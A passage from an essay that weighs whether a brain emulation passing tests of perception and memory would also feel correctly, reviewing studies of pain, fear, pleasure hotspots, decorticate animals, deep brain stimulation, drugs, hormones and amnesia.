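- Damage to the amygdala disrupts bodily responses to threats but leaves people able to feel fear.

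This is a good argument against identifying fear with activity in the amygdala, but a weaker one against Merker or Solms, who put the source of feeling elsewhere. Most of the argument also depends on what people say they feel, and speech needs cortex whether or not feeling does. LeDoux and Brown concentrate on fear and accept that their conclusions may not apply equally to every emotion. Pain seems harder for their theory to explain, because it is less obvious that someone must interpret a burn before it hurts.

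Cortex has a somewhat different role in the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. *Using the theory of constructed emotion* explains that Barrett distinguishes core affect, a combination of pleasantness and arousal, from specific emotions such as anger. A specific emotion is the brain's best guess about what is going on, based on signals from the body, past experience and the social situation. The brain might interpret a racing heart as excitement at a party but as dread in a hospital. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) quotes Barrett's proposal that large networks, mostly in cortex, build this model of the body in the world. It objects that the theory does not start from rewards and punishments, which produce emotions and set the goals of actions in the paper's rival account.

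Cortical views of affect leave the most room for inferring correct feeling from good results on cognitive tests. Tests of attention and working memory exercise the networks that LeDoux and Brown consider essential to feeling, and memory tests check some of the knowledge that, according to Barrett, turns a bodily state into grief or embarrassment. On these views, an emulation that does well on such tests probably has much of the machinery it needs to feel correctly.

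An emulation with an accurate copy of someone's cortex could still feel the wrong things. If its simulated heart raced for no reason, it might conclude that something terrible was about to happen. Cells below the cortex, such as the brainstem's serotonin and noradrenaline cells, also influence how the cortex works, so a good test score in a calm, wakeful state doesn't show how the same cortex would behave in another state. On these views, tests of cognition are better evidence about which emotions an emulation can have than about when it has them or how much they hurt.

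### The hotspot view

*Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) uses 'liking', in quotation marks, for a measurable reaction to something pleasant, such as a baby licking its lips at a sweet taste. It distinguishes this reaction from the conscious feeling of liking. The two usually occur together, but in some experiments people reacted to stimuli too brief or mild for them to feel any pleasure.

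In their view, small, scattered "hedonic hotspots" can intensify 'liking'. They lie in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, two structures deep in the front half of the brain, and in the brainstem's parabrachial nucleus. Newer evidence adds sites in two areas of cortex, the insula and the orbitofrontal cortex, which is behind the eyes.

Brain scans had suggested a larger role for cortex, because activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex follows how pleasant a food tastes and falls as people eat their fill. But this correlation doesn't show that the activity causes pleasure. Surgeons performing lobotomies in the 1950s removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobe in thousands of patients, who kept most of their pleasures as far as anyone could tell. Another patient, who had lost the orbitofrontal cortex, the front of the insula, the amygdala and several other areas,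 still reported "a strong feeling of happiness". These cases count against any theory on which those areas are necessary for pleasure. LeDoux and Brown could reply that the last patient kept other parts of the cortical networks they describe.

The hotspot view combines elements of both rival views. Kringelbach and Berridge (2009) wrote that 'liking' need not be conscious, and that orbitofrontal and related cortex turns it into felt pleasure. An emulation might therefore need working hotspots to react correctly to a reward and working cortex to feel pleasure from it.

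An emulation could have faulty hotspots and still score very high for overall accuracy, because the hotspots are so small. Each one mapped so far in rats fills about a cubic millimetre, and a rat's brain is around 2,000 times larger, so a dozen faulty hotspots would take up less than 1 per cent of an emulated rat's brain.

### Animals without a cortex

Surgeons have removed the cortex from rats and cats, some newborn and some adult. According to Merker's review, the rats recover well enough that a casual observer watching them in an ordinary cage would notice nothing grossly wrong, though an expert could tell from their posture and movement. They groom, play, swim, defend themselves and mate, and females operated on as newborns can later raise pups. Some of these behaviours are incomplete or a little odd. Cats that lost their cortex in infancy can still use sight to choose the correct arm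 of a T-shaped maze.

*Affect before diagnosis* describes a class exercise in which Panksepp had sixteen graduate students spend half an hour watching pairs of rats. In each pair, one rat had lost its cortex at three days old and the other had undergone sham surgery. Twelve students misidentified which rat had no cortex, mostly because the rat without one seemed more engaged and exploratory. If all sixteen had guessed independently, twelve or more would be wrong about one time in 26, so this is only weak evidence that the rats without a cortex seemed livelier. It does suggest that the students couldn't recognise the missing cortex.

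These animals show that emotional behaviour doesn't require cortex. This is a problem for anyone who treats such behaviour as proof of cortical feeling, but LeDoux and Brown don't treat it that way. They expect survival circuits to keep working without cortex, so they could accept every observation and still deny that the rats feel afraid. The experiments also don't favour the brainstem over the hotspots in the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, because removing the cortex leaves both structures in place.

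They also complicate the idea that the cortex produces cognition and the structures below it produce feeling. Rats without a cortex did as well as normal rats on a number of learning tests. An emulated rat that passes the same tests might therefore be relying on structures below the cortex, which would be some evidence that those structures work. But an intact rat may pass mainly by using its cortex, and we can't tell from a pass alone which structures the emulation used.

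### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most of its cerebral hemispheres, often because of a stroke, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem can survive intact. Doctors have routinely classified these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. For a 1999 paper, the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four of them under good conditions and judged all four to be conscious by the ordinary standards of a neurological examination.

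To gather more evidence, Merker joined an internet group for the children's parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their messages and kept about 1,200 that described the children's behaviour. In October 2004 he also spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and recorded four hours of video. The children smiled and laughed, and they cried or arched their backs when something displeased them. Play with a familiar adult could take a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children had favourite tunes or toys, and a few would kick hanging trinkets to make a noise and seem delighted with the result.

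Few of these children have lost all of their cortex, so the surviving pieces might explain what they do. Merker replies that the surviving cortex doesn't match the children's abilities. Some visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex rarely does, yet the children generally hear better than they see. He also cites a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She smiled, and an examination after her death found no brain tissue above the thalamus.

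The way Merker collected his evidence is a weakness. He chose which messages to keep, their writers loved the children, and nobody who was unaware of the diagnosis scored the videos. But it is hard to believe that parents and neurologists imagined all this laughter and crying. The more serious dispute is whether the children feel anything when they laugh and cry.

Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but distinguishes being awake from having experiences. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that neither the children's nor the rats' behaviour seems to require self-reflection. Merker can agree, since by consciousness he means any experience at all, including a vague feeling one doesn't reflect on.

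The philosopher Matthias Michel raises a harder objection in Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*. People with blindsight respond to things they say they can't see, so perhaps the children respond to tickling without feeling it. Solms answers that we have the same evidence for the children's feelings as for a dog's or a cat's. But Michel accepts that dogs and cats are conscious partly because they have a cortex, so this won't persuade him. Merker's most interesting reply is that the children have absence seizures, in which a person briefly stares and stops responding, and that parents easily recognise when a child is "back". He considers this weighty evidence that the children have a consciousness to interrupt, though a seizure could also interrupt unconscious responses.

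Researchers still disagree. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* calls claims of this kind overreaching and objects to basing them on motor behaviour, but *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) cites Merker in support of a basic, non-cortical form of consciousness that includes pain. The children's behaviour is some evidence that a brainstem can support feeling, but not enough to convince someone who already thinks cortex is necessary.

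Emulations would copy brains that developed with a cortex, so the children are an imperfect guide to them. Adults who suffer massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically end up in a vegetative state. Merker attributes this to the damage also disrupting brainstem mechanisms that normally receive input from the cortex. If so, even the brainstem view allows some transfer, because an adult's affective circuits would need a reasonably accurate cortex to work normally. The circuits themselves would also need to be emulated accurately.

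### Scoring a rat's reaction to sugar

Researchers find hotspots by injecting tiny amounts of a drug into a rat's brain and then using the taste reactivity test, in which they count the rat's movements in response to tastes. Rats respond to sweet tastes by rhythmically sticking out their tongues and licking their paws, and to bitter ones by gaping and shaking their heads. Human babies and other primates make similar faces.

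In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) used the test to look for a hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, a region on the underside of the brain that receives signals about smell. They fitted each rat with tubes leading to the brain and the mouth. On a test day they injected 0.2 microlitres of liquid into each side of the brain, waited 25 minutes, and ran a weak sugar solution into the rat's mouth for a minute while filming its face from below. Because the sugar flowed in directly, the rat did not have to want or seek it. They scored the video frame by frame, grouping repeated movements so that common ones, such as tongue protrusions, would not outweigh rare ones, such as paw licks. They injected each rat with a harmless liquid on one day and three different drugs on others.

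In 13 rats injected in the front inner part of the region, an opioid drug produced about five more 'liking' reactions than the harmless liquid (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.0), and the other two drugs also increased them. The rats did not make these movements before the sugar arrived, so the drugs had not simply made them lick. In 12 other rats, injections a little further out did not increase 'liking', and the opioid reduced it slightly. Murata and Berridge suggest that this second site may be a "coldspot", but the evidence is weaker because the overall comparison between treatments there was not statistically significant.

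The test measures only tongue movements, but Berridge and Kringelbach argue that these aren't simple reflexes, even though the brainstem contains the basic circuitry for making them. The same sugar provokes fewer 'liking' reactions in a full rat than in a hungry one, and a rat reacts differently to a taste after learning to avoid it. Rats also come to prefer places where they received opioid injections into the nucleus accumbens hotspot. This evidence makes it reasonable to treat the movements as a sign of how much the rat values the taste, but they can't show that the rat consciously enjoys it.

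Damage to different hotspots has very different effects. A rat with damage to the hotspot in the ventral pallidum reacts to sugar as if it were disgusting. Damage to the nucleus accumbens doesn't reduce 'liking', although opioids injected into its hotspot can double it. An emulated rat with a simulated mouth could take the same sugar test, and it would probably be obvious at once if its ventral pallidum didn't work. If its nucleus accumbens hotspot didn't work, the rat might react normally to ordinary sugar and lack only the most intense pleasures.

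Builders would also have to get the local chemistry right, because opioids have different effects in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. In the hotspot at the front of the shell, they at least double 'liking', but further back they halve it. Nearly 90 per cent of the nucleus accumbens seems unable to increase 'liking' at all.

If surgeons remove the whole upper forebrain, including the ventral pallidum, but leave the hypothalamus and thalamus, animals show intense disgust. If surgeons remove those two structures as well, leaving only the brainstem, animals can again react positively to sweetness. Berridge and Kringelbach think the forebrain normally inhibits a disgust circuit around the hypothalamus. If so, a reaction can depend on the balance between several levels of the brain, and looking for one place that produces it would be a mistake.

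### A depression that began with a current

Schildkrout's *Depression With an Uncommon Cause* retells a case that Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues reported in 1999. The patient was a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Surgeons had implanted an electrode on each side of her brain to treat her stiffness and slowness. Ten days later, the team was testing the four contacts on each electrode to find the best combination.

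Within five seconds of the team switching on the lowest contact on the left, in a part of the midbrain called the substantia nigra, she leaned to one side and began to cry. "I no longer wish to live, to see anything, hear anything, feel anything," she said. When asked whether she was in pain, she said no, she was fed up with life. Her despair lifted within 90 seconds of the team switching the current off. She remembered the whole episode, and for about five minutes afterwards she was mildly euphoric, joking with the examiner and pulling his tie.

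With her permission, the team repeated the stimulation twice, and the depression came and went each time. Pretending to switch on the current had no effect. Stimulation through the contact two millimetres higher did not cause depression and became part of her successful treatment.

Other patients have had similar experiences. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* (Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues, 2009) describes a man who felt severe fear whenever surgeons tested an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, just above the midbrain. He later became depressed, and treatment didn't help, although his movement was excellent. The depression vanished abruptly when doctors switched to a different electrode contact. *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* (Simmons and Dashtipour, 2015) reports on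 another patient, who scored 15 on a depression questionnaire before stimulation, 19 during it and 6 afterwards. The rise was small because his score was already high before stimulation, but the drop is striking.

These cases show that a signal in a very small, deep region can cause despair or terror that a person can describe, but not that the feeling arises there. Bejjani and colleagues thought the current had probably affected fibres entering, leaving or passing through the substantia nigra. Some researchers argue that the resulting activity becomes a feeling only when it reaches cortex. In *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, Coppola (2023) notes that changes in any part of the brain may alter experience, so a change in mood after stimulation is weak evidence about where mood is produced.

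Throughout this dispute, the patients who can describe their feelings have a cortex, and the animals and children without one can't describe anything. Focused ultrasound through the skull, a new technique, may help because it can stimulate deep brain structures without surgery. Michel told Scientific American that he would be "blown away" if someone who had lost the feeling of pain through cortical damage regained it during deep stimulation.

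Bejjani's patient could speak, answer questions and form memories while she was in despair, and Sabolek's patient moved very well during a depression that lasted until his doctors changed the electrode contact. Whether their feelings arose in the midbrain or in the cortex, a faulty signal from below the cortex caused them. An emulation with an accurate cortex and the same fault could feel the same despair, and a test of its movement or memory could easily miss it.

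## Can perception and memory stay intact while affect changes?

Researchers have changed how people feel with hypnosis, drugs and hormones, which are gentler than an electrode in the midbrain. Some also measured what the same people could perceive, and one study compared emotions that lasted with memories that were lost. If a living brain can still perform tasks as well when its affect changes, an emulation could too. The evidence is fairly good for pain and more limited elsewhere, mostly because few of the researchers set out to test cognition.

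### The strength of a pain and its unpleasantness

Pain researchers usually ask people to rate both how intense a painful stimulus is and how unpleasant it is. The two ratings tend to rise and fall together, and *Pain and the emotional brain* notes that this close correlation makes them hard to study separately.

Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnosis to separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997). Their volunteers held a hand in painfully hot water for a minute. Rainville writes in *Neural Bases of Hypnosis* that the team set the temperature for each person, between 45 and 47.5 °C, so that the pain scored between 40 and 60 out of 100. To make the pain less unpleasant, they told hypnotised volunteers that they would still feel the burning and pricking but find it surprisingly agreeable,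 and that comfort would spread through their whole body. To make it more unpleasant, they suggested the opposite.

Ratings of unpleasantness went up or down as suggested, while ratings of intensity stayed about the same. Brain scans of eight volunteers showed a matching change in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the hemispheres, but not in the main cortical area for touch. The suggestions, rather than hypnosis itself, seem to have caused the change. *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* reports that hypnosis without suggestions about pain had little effect on the brain's response to the heat.

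The team also tried suggestions about intensity, for example that people could turn down a dial on the sensation until the hand went numb. This time both ratings moved together, as Rainville (1998), in *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation*, explains. The results fit a model in which the brain first registers how strong a pain is and then how bad it is. A simple version would be

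U = a × I + c

where U is unpleasantness, I is intensity, a is how much each unit of intensity adds to the unpleasantness, and c stands for everything else that makes a pain better or worse. Suggestions about the sensation change I, so U changes as well. Suggestions about comfort change only c. If an emulation gives the same intensity ratings as its original, that is evidence about I but not about a or c.

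The relationship may be looser than the formula implies. In *The effects of hypnotic suggestion on pain report*, Malone, Kurtz and Strube gave electric shocks to 45 highly suggestible volunteers. A suggestion of pain relief changed how intense the shocks seemed but not how unpleasant they were, which fits the formula only if a or c happened to change by just the right amount. A suggestion to relax made the shocks less unpleasant. The two studies used different painful stimuli and rating methods, so they may not directly conflict. In both, one rating changed without the other.

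The scanning study calls for caution, partly because the team picked its eight volunteers from earlier experiments for having the largest changes in unpleasantness ratings and the smallest in intensity ratings. The steady intensity ratings are therefore partly a result of how the volunteers were chosen. In the earlier group experiment, where the team had not selected people this way, Rainville describes the changes in intensity as "minimal", which allows for some change. People who have just heard that they will feel comfortable might also report comfort to be polite. The scans are some evidence against this, but someone trying to oblige might also think about the pain differently, which could affect the scans.

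A more important limitation for emulation is that hypnosis doesn't damage the volunteers' affective circuits, so the experiment can't show that someone with faulty circuits would perceive heat normally. It does show that you can't tell how much a person minds a pain just from how intense they find it.

*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that volunteers under hypnosis responded as quickly and accurately on the study's task as they normally did, even though their brains responded less to pain. This is only partial evidence that ordinary tasks can miss a change in feeling, because the researchers didn't collect pain ratings on each trial and so couldn't link the brain activity to what people felt. Still, a maze or vocabulary test would very probably have missed the change in Rainville's volunteers, while asking them how unpleasant the water was would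 have revealed it.

### Morphine at low doses

Patients sometimes say that after taking morphine they still feel the pain but it no longer bothers them. *A psychophysical analysis of morphine analgesia* (Price et al., 1985) tested something close to this. People received an injection and then rated five-second applications of heat at 45 to 51 °C.

| Morphine per kilogram of body weight | Reliable drop in unpleasantness | Reliable drop in intensity |
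|---|---|---|
| 0.04 mg | Yes | No |
| 0.06 mg | Yes | No |
| 0.08 mg | Yes | Yes |

For a 70-kilogram person, these doses are 2.8, 4.2 and 5.6 milligrams. An opioid can apparently dull the unpleasantness of pain at a dose too low to change its intensity much.

The separation is less clear than it looks in the table. The lower doses could have reduced both ratings, with only the larger reduction being statistically significant. To show that morphine affects unpleasantness more, researchers would have to compare the two reductions directly. Results with fentanyl, another opioid, were mixed. In people with low back pain, it reduced the intensity and unpleasantness of experimental heat almost equally, but it reduced the unpleasantness of their back pain more than its intensity.

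The morphine result is more relevant to emulation than the hypnosis result because it involves the chemistry that a wiring diagram leaves out. Suppose an emulation's opioid signalling is slightly too strong, as if it were always on a small dose of morphine. It might rate the heat of a stove correctly but mind a burn less than the original person would. If the effect matched that of the lower doses, I expect most ordinary tests would not detect it. If it matched that of the highest dose, a careful test of heat perception would detect it, and a test of alertness might too, since opioids make people drowsy.

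### Recognising pain without minding it

People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, recognise pain but seem not to care about it. The physicians Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the classic case in 1928. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, their patient could tell sharp from blunt all over her body, yet didn't find painful stimuli unpleasant. When the examiners pricked, pinched or struck her, she reacted weakly or not at all. Schilder and Stengel wrote that she "never attempts to avoid the investigator", as quoted in *Pain suffering and the self*.

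Researchers have reported only about 30 cases since. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described the largest group, six patients, in 1988. All six could identify a stimulus as painful, and none had a basic loss of sensation. They didn't pull away from painful stimuli on any part of the body or flinch at threatening gestures, and five of them didn't react to spoken threats. They seemed unconcerned about their lack of reaction and unable to learn to protect themselves.

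Berthier's patients had suffered strokes that damaged the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the damage often spread to neighbouring areas, that Berthier's team tested the patients soon after their strokes, and that nobody has since replicated the finding in other patients with insula damage. It also describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides but still responded emotionally to pain. This is a strong objection to the idea that insula damage causes asymbolia, but it doesn't show that the patients with asymbolia minded their pain.

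It is also unclear what these patients have lost. The older view is that the damage disconnects the sensation of pain from the emotional response to it. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* instead compares the condition to depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from their own experiences. On that reading, the pain may seem not to matter to patients because it hardly seems to be happening to them. On either view, their failure to react to threats suggests that the problem extends beyond pain.

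An emulation with the same damage would pass a test of whether it can tell sharp from blunt, but it might well fail others. Schilder and Stengel's patient had aphasia, a loss of language, which a vocabulary test would reveal at once. Most people with aphasia still mind pain, so the builders would take the failure as a sign of damaged language. If they repaired only the emulation's language, it would pass the vocabulary test and still be indifferent to injury. A task that required it to learn to avoid something painful would be far more informative, but few proposed tests for human emulations include one.

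### Ketamine and a puff of air

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that, at lower doses, leaves people awake but detached from themselves and their surroundings. *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (Kauvar, Richman and colleagues, 2025) tested how ketamine affects responses to a mildly unpleasant puff of air in the eye. People and mice normally blink almost at once, then keep the eye partly closed for a while. Kauvar and colleagues treat the blink as a reflex and the later closure as a sign of emotion.

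In the first experiment, four healthy volunteers each received ketamine on one visit and salt water on another, 10 to 14 days apart and in random order. About half an hour into each 40-minute infusion, a device used in eye examinations delivered forty puffs of air. The team filmed the eyelids and compared how far they closed 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after a puff with how far they closed 0.3 to 0.8 seconds after it.

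With salt water, volunteers called the puffs unpleasant, and one said "it made me jump!" With ketamine, they still blinked and knew the puffs were happening, but the later eye closure shrank and they largely stopped describing the puffs as unpleasant. The volunteers whose later closure shrank most also reported the largest change in how the puffs felt. With four people, this is only suggestive. They had all taken ketamine before, so they could presumably tell which infusion they were getting, although neither they nor the staff were told.

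Five mice showed the same pattern. When the team gave them eight puffs, three seconds apart, the later closure grew with each puff and faded slowly after the last. In a separate test, six mice also licked less at a spout of sweet liquid after a series of puffs, which suggests the puffs had put them in a generally worse state. On ketamine, the mice still blinked, but the later closure no longer built up.

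The team then recorded from neurons across the mouse brain and found activity that built up and faded in much the same way. A simple model described it well. During a puff, the activity x rises from its current level x₀ towards a ceiling S:

x(t) = x₀ + (S − x₀)(1 − e^(−t/τ_B))

Between puffs it decays with a time constant τ_P, by the same formula as the slow activity in aggressive mice. To reproduce the effect of ketamine, Kauvar and colleagues only had to shorten τ_P. Changing S or τ_B instead didn't fit the recordings. The next table shows why this matters for testing. It uses invented values (S = 1 and τ_B = 0.5 seconds) and the timing of the mouse experiment, with quarter-second puffs.

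| Activity | Slow decay (τ_P = 10 s) | Fast decay (τ_P = 1 s) |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the first puff | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| At the end of the eighth puff | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Ten seconds after the eighth puff | 0.27 | Almost 0 |

An emulated mouse with the wrong τ_P would respond correctly to a single puff. The error would appear only if puffs came close together or if someone kept observing the mouse after the puffs stopped.

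Kauvar and colleagues also recorded from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. In these patients, too, ketamine preserved the fast response to a puff and reduced the lasting one. But the team analysed only 7 of the 16 patients who received puffs. They excluded two because of how they had received the drug, and kept the others only if ketamine had significantly reduced their later eye closure and the closure had then recovered. Some of the patients who didn't meet these criteria were taking medicine that can weaken ketamine's effects, and others had barely shown any later closure before ketamine. The recordings therefore show what happens in the brain when the effect occurs, but not how often it occurs.

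The later eye closure may not measure only emotion. Ketamine separated the two stages in mice, but buprenorphine, an opioid, did not. If opioids make unpleasant things less unpleasant, as the morphine study suggests, it is a little surprising that buprenorphine didn't selectively reduce the emotional part of the response. Perhaps a puff of air is unpleasant in a way that opioids don't relieve, or perhaps the closure partly reflects something other than emotion.

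This is also the case where ordinary tasks would be most likely to reveal a change. Ketamine shortened the mouse brain's lasting response to a harmless tone as well, so its effect isn't specific to affect. It works by blocking NMDA receptors, which respond to the transmitter glutamate. Kauvar and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys needed these receptors to keep information in mind for 2.5 seconds. They didn't test their own participants' memory, but an emulation with the same fault would probably do badly at remembering which letter it saw two steps ago. It would still notice every puff, so a good score on short-term memory would be much stronger evidence against this fault than a good score on perception.

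### The same hormones with different effects

Some women become depressed, anxious or irritable in the days before each period and recover soon after it starts. *Steroid Hormone Sensitivity in Reproductive Mood Disorders* reports that studies have found no consistent abnormality in these women's hormone levels. The leading explanation is that they respond abnormally to normal changes in their hormones.

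In the best-known test of this idea, published in 1998, Schmidt and colleagues suppressed and then restored the ovarian hormones of women with and without premenstrual syndrome. Only the women with the syndrome had mood changes, although both groups went through the same hormonal changes.

Researchers still use this design, as Nguyen, Reuter and colleagues (2017) did in *The steroid metabolome in women with premenstrual dysphoric disorder*, a study of the syndrome's severe form. *Subgenual cingulate resting regional cerebral blood flow in premenstrual dysphoric disorder* describes one version. For six months, women receive a monthly injection of leuprolide, which stops the ovaries from releasing oestradiol and progesterone. They take nothing else for the first three months. Women with the disorder continue only if their symptoms have gone, meaning a score below 5 on a standard symptom scale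 and no sign of a monthly cycle. For the next three months, the women also receive replacement hormones, and neither they nor the staff know which treatment they are getting at any time.

Only the women who improve continue to the second half of such a study, so that half shows how hormones affect women who respond to the treatment, not everyone with the disorder. The design is otherwise convincing, because the same women go through both conditions, and the results from women without the disorder show that the hormones don't simply make everybody feel worse.

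This result complicates building an emulation. A blood test before the scan would show normal hormone levels, and the builders could copy them exactly, but the emulation would still have the wrong moods if its neurons responded to the hormones as an average woman's do. If the builders held its hormones at a steady low level to keep the software simple, it might never have a bad week, much like a woman on leuprolide.

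The experiment concerns mood and doesn't establish that memory or attention stayed the same, so by itself it doesn't show a dissociation between affect and cognition. Low mood may well have made it harder for some of the women to concentrate. But even a very sensitive test would find no difference if testers examined the emulation on a single simulated day, in a week when its original would have felt fine.

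### Sadness without the memory of its cause

Memory can also fail while an emotion persists. *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (Feinstein, Duff and Tranel, 2010) reports a study of people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. These patients forget most new events within minutes because the hippocampus is essential for forming lasting memories.

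Five patients watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips on one day and happy ones on another. The sad scenes included a funeral from *Steel Magnolias*, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*. Five to ten minutes after the clips, the researchers tested what the patients remembered. They also asked the patients how they felt four times: before the clips, straight afterwards, after the memory test, and about 20 to 30 minutes after the clips.

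Five patients with amnesia still felt the emotions that film clips had caused after they had forgotten the clips. Medical Xpress's *Study: Patients with amnesia still feel emotions* (2010) reports that healthy people recalled about 30 details from each set of clips, while one patient recalled none. According to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, a comparison group of five remembered six to eight times as much as the patients. One woman with amnesia cried for several minutes during the sad clips, couldn't remember any details of them afterwards, and stayed sad for well over half an hour.

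The effect appeared in all five people, though that is a very small group, and a later study of people with Alzheimer's disease found something similar. Four of those patients remembered nothing about the sad films. Discover reports that all four were still sad after the memory test, and three were still sad half an hour later.

The patients would fail an ordinary memory test, but their emotions are mostly intact. An emulation with a broken hippocampus could likewise be upset by something that happened an hour ago and have no idea why. The patients are a good reason for its builders to take its complaints seriously even though its memory is faulty.

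The separation isn't complete, however. The patients' sadness lasted longer than that of healthy people, and in two of them it didn't fade at all during the study. Feinstein suggested that people find it harder to get over a feeling when they don't know where it came from. Similarly, one patient said that when she feels very sad, she has to find out why. The psychologist Merel Kindt told National Geographic that the team could easily have tested this explanation by telling the patients why they were sad, and she was disappointed that it hadn't.

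If Feinstein is right, memory helps to regulate sadness even though sadness can continue without it. A good score on memory tests would then be modest evidence that an emulation's bad moods will end when they should, but not that the right things cause them.

### How sensitive the tests would have to be

A defender of full transfer could reply that affect and cognition may only seem to separate because most of these studies barely looked for cognitive changes. Rating the heat of water tests a tiny part of perception, and Kauvar and colleagues did not test memory at all. Outside the laboratory, depressed people often struggle to concentrate, chronic pain is distracting, and opioids can impair attention and memory.

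Small studies easily miss real changes, which is a serious objection to claims that perception and memory stayed intact. If researchers test eight people twice each, they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change only if the average change is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the changes, which is a large effect. An unchanged score in a study that small is compatible with a moderate decline.

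But an emulation's builders would face the same difficulty. Everyone's scores vary from day to day, so a fair test has to allow the emulation some variation too. Suppose a fault in its mood lowers its average score by 0.3 of the original's day-to-day standard deviation. Also suppose the builders know the original's average exactly and pass the emulation if its average falls within two standard errors of that value. As in the earlier example, the last column starts from a one in ten chance that the affective circuits match.

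| Independent test sessions | Sound emulations that pass | Faulty emulations that pass | Chance of a match after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 94% | 10% |
| 20 | 95% | 74% | 12% |
| 100 | 95% | 16% | 40% |

One session is almost useless for detecting a small impairment, but a hundred sessions make a real difference. The objection is therefore right in principle that if low mood always impairs cognition a little, enough testing will reveal it. Builders could run an emulation through hundreds of sessions, restarting it each time so that it didn't learn the answers. Getting enough data from the original person would be harder, because they get tired, improve with practice and may have died before more testing could be done.

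Even a reliable drop in scores would not show what was wrong, because poor concentration could come from depression, pain or a fault in attention unrelated to affect. The calculation doesn't help if a fault leaves the scores unchanged. A small change in how much a burn hurts could easily have no effect on them if the emulation isn't burned during the test.

### From possible to likely

These cases make it hard to deny that, at least for pain, affect can change while some perception stays the same. In terms of Bayes's rule, the chance that an emulation passes with faulty affective circuits is not zero. But the cases are very weak evidence of how large that chance is, because researchers looked for separations, often chose the people who showed them most clearly, and had little reason to count the people in whom affect and perception changed together.

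Morphine acts on particular receptors in a brain that otherwise works normally, but a bad scan or a poor neuron model in an emulation would probably affect vision, language or movement as well as feeling. This is a good reason to expect correct thought and perception to come with correct feeling more often in an emulation than in a patient on a low dose of morphine.

However, people build software by testing it and fixing what fails, and this can make the tests worse at detecting faulty affect. Imagine 100 early versions of an emulation, all with faulty affective circuits, of which 80 also fail tests of ordinary tasks. The builders then fix whatever made those 80 fail. If the repairs also correct the affective circuits, the tests have helped the builders fix affect in those 80 versions. If the repairs correct only vision, language and memory, all 100 versions will pass with their affective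 circuits as faulty as before.

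## Do ordinary tasks depend on the affective systems?

Some ordinary tasks depend on affective circuits. Mice without dopamine barely move or eat, and monkeys with too little of it in the prefrontal cortex forget where they saw a light a few seconds earlier. Other parts of the affective system, such as the chemistry that suppresses pain, seem to do very little during a typical test.

### The evolutionary argument

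William James gave the classic version of this argument in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1890. Harmful things mostly feel bad and useful things mostly feel good. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, this would be an odd coincidence, because burning could just as easily feel delightful and breathing agonising. Natural selection can explain the match only if feelings, or the circuits that produce them, change what animals do.

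A defender of transfer can argue that if affective circuits evolved to guide behaviour, badly wrong ones should spoil behaviour somewhere, so an emulation that behaves correctly everywhere should have roughly the right circuits. The anatomy of the dopamine system is consistent with this argument. According to *Striatal Circuits as a Common Node for Autism Pathophysiology*, the system developed together with the movement circuits of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to select actions, and it greatly increases the influence of rewards on behaviour.

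The weak point in this argument is the word "everywhere". Natural selection acts on whole lives, including famines, fights and births, while a test battery covers a few hours. Selection can also remove faults with tiny effects. Suppose a fault in a rat's fear circuits lowers its chance of surviving to breed from 50 to 49.5 per cent. The ratio of carriers to healthy rats then falls by 1 per cent per generation, reaching about a twentieth of its starting value after 300 generations. A researcher would need about 157,000 rats in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same difference in survival in one generation. Evolution can therefore keep affective circuits accurate by removing faults whose effects no test battery would detect.

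### Mice that starve beside food

The best evidence for transfer comes from mice that cannot make dopamine. In *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, Zhou and Palmiter (1995) disabled the gene for an enzyme that neurons need to make dopamine, then restored the gene in the cells that make noradrenaline. The mice became inactive and stopped feeding a few weeks after birth. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) note in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* that such mice starve to death even when very tasty food is freely available. But within minutes of an injection of L-DOPA, which their neurons can turn into dopamine, Zhou and Palmiter's mice moved and ate more than normal mice.

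The dopamine neurons and their projections looked normal, so a wiring diagram might have shown nothing wrong. If builders made an emulation from that diagram and left out dopamine, it would lie still next to its food, so a very simple test of behaviour would reveal the missing chemistry.

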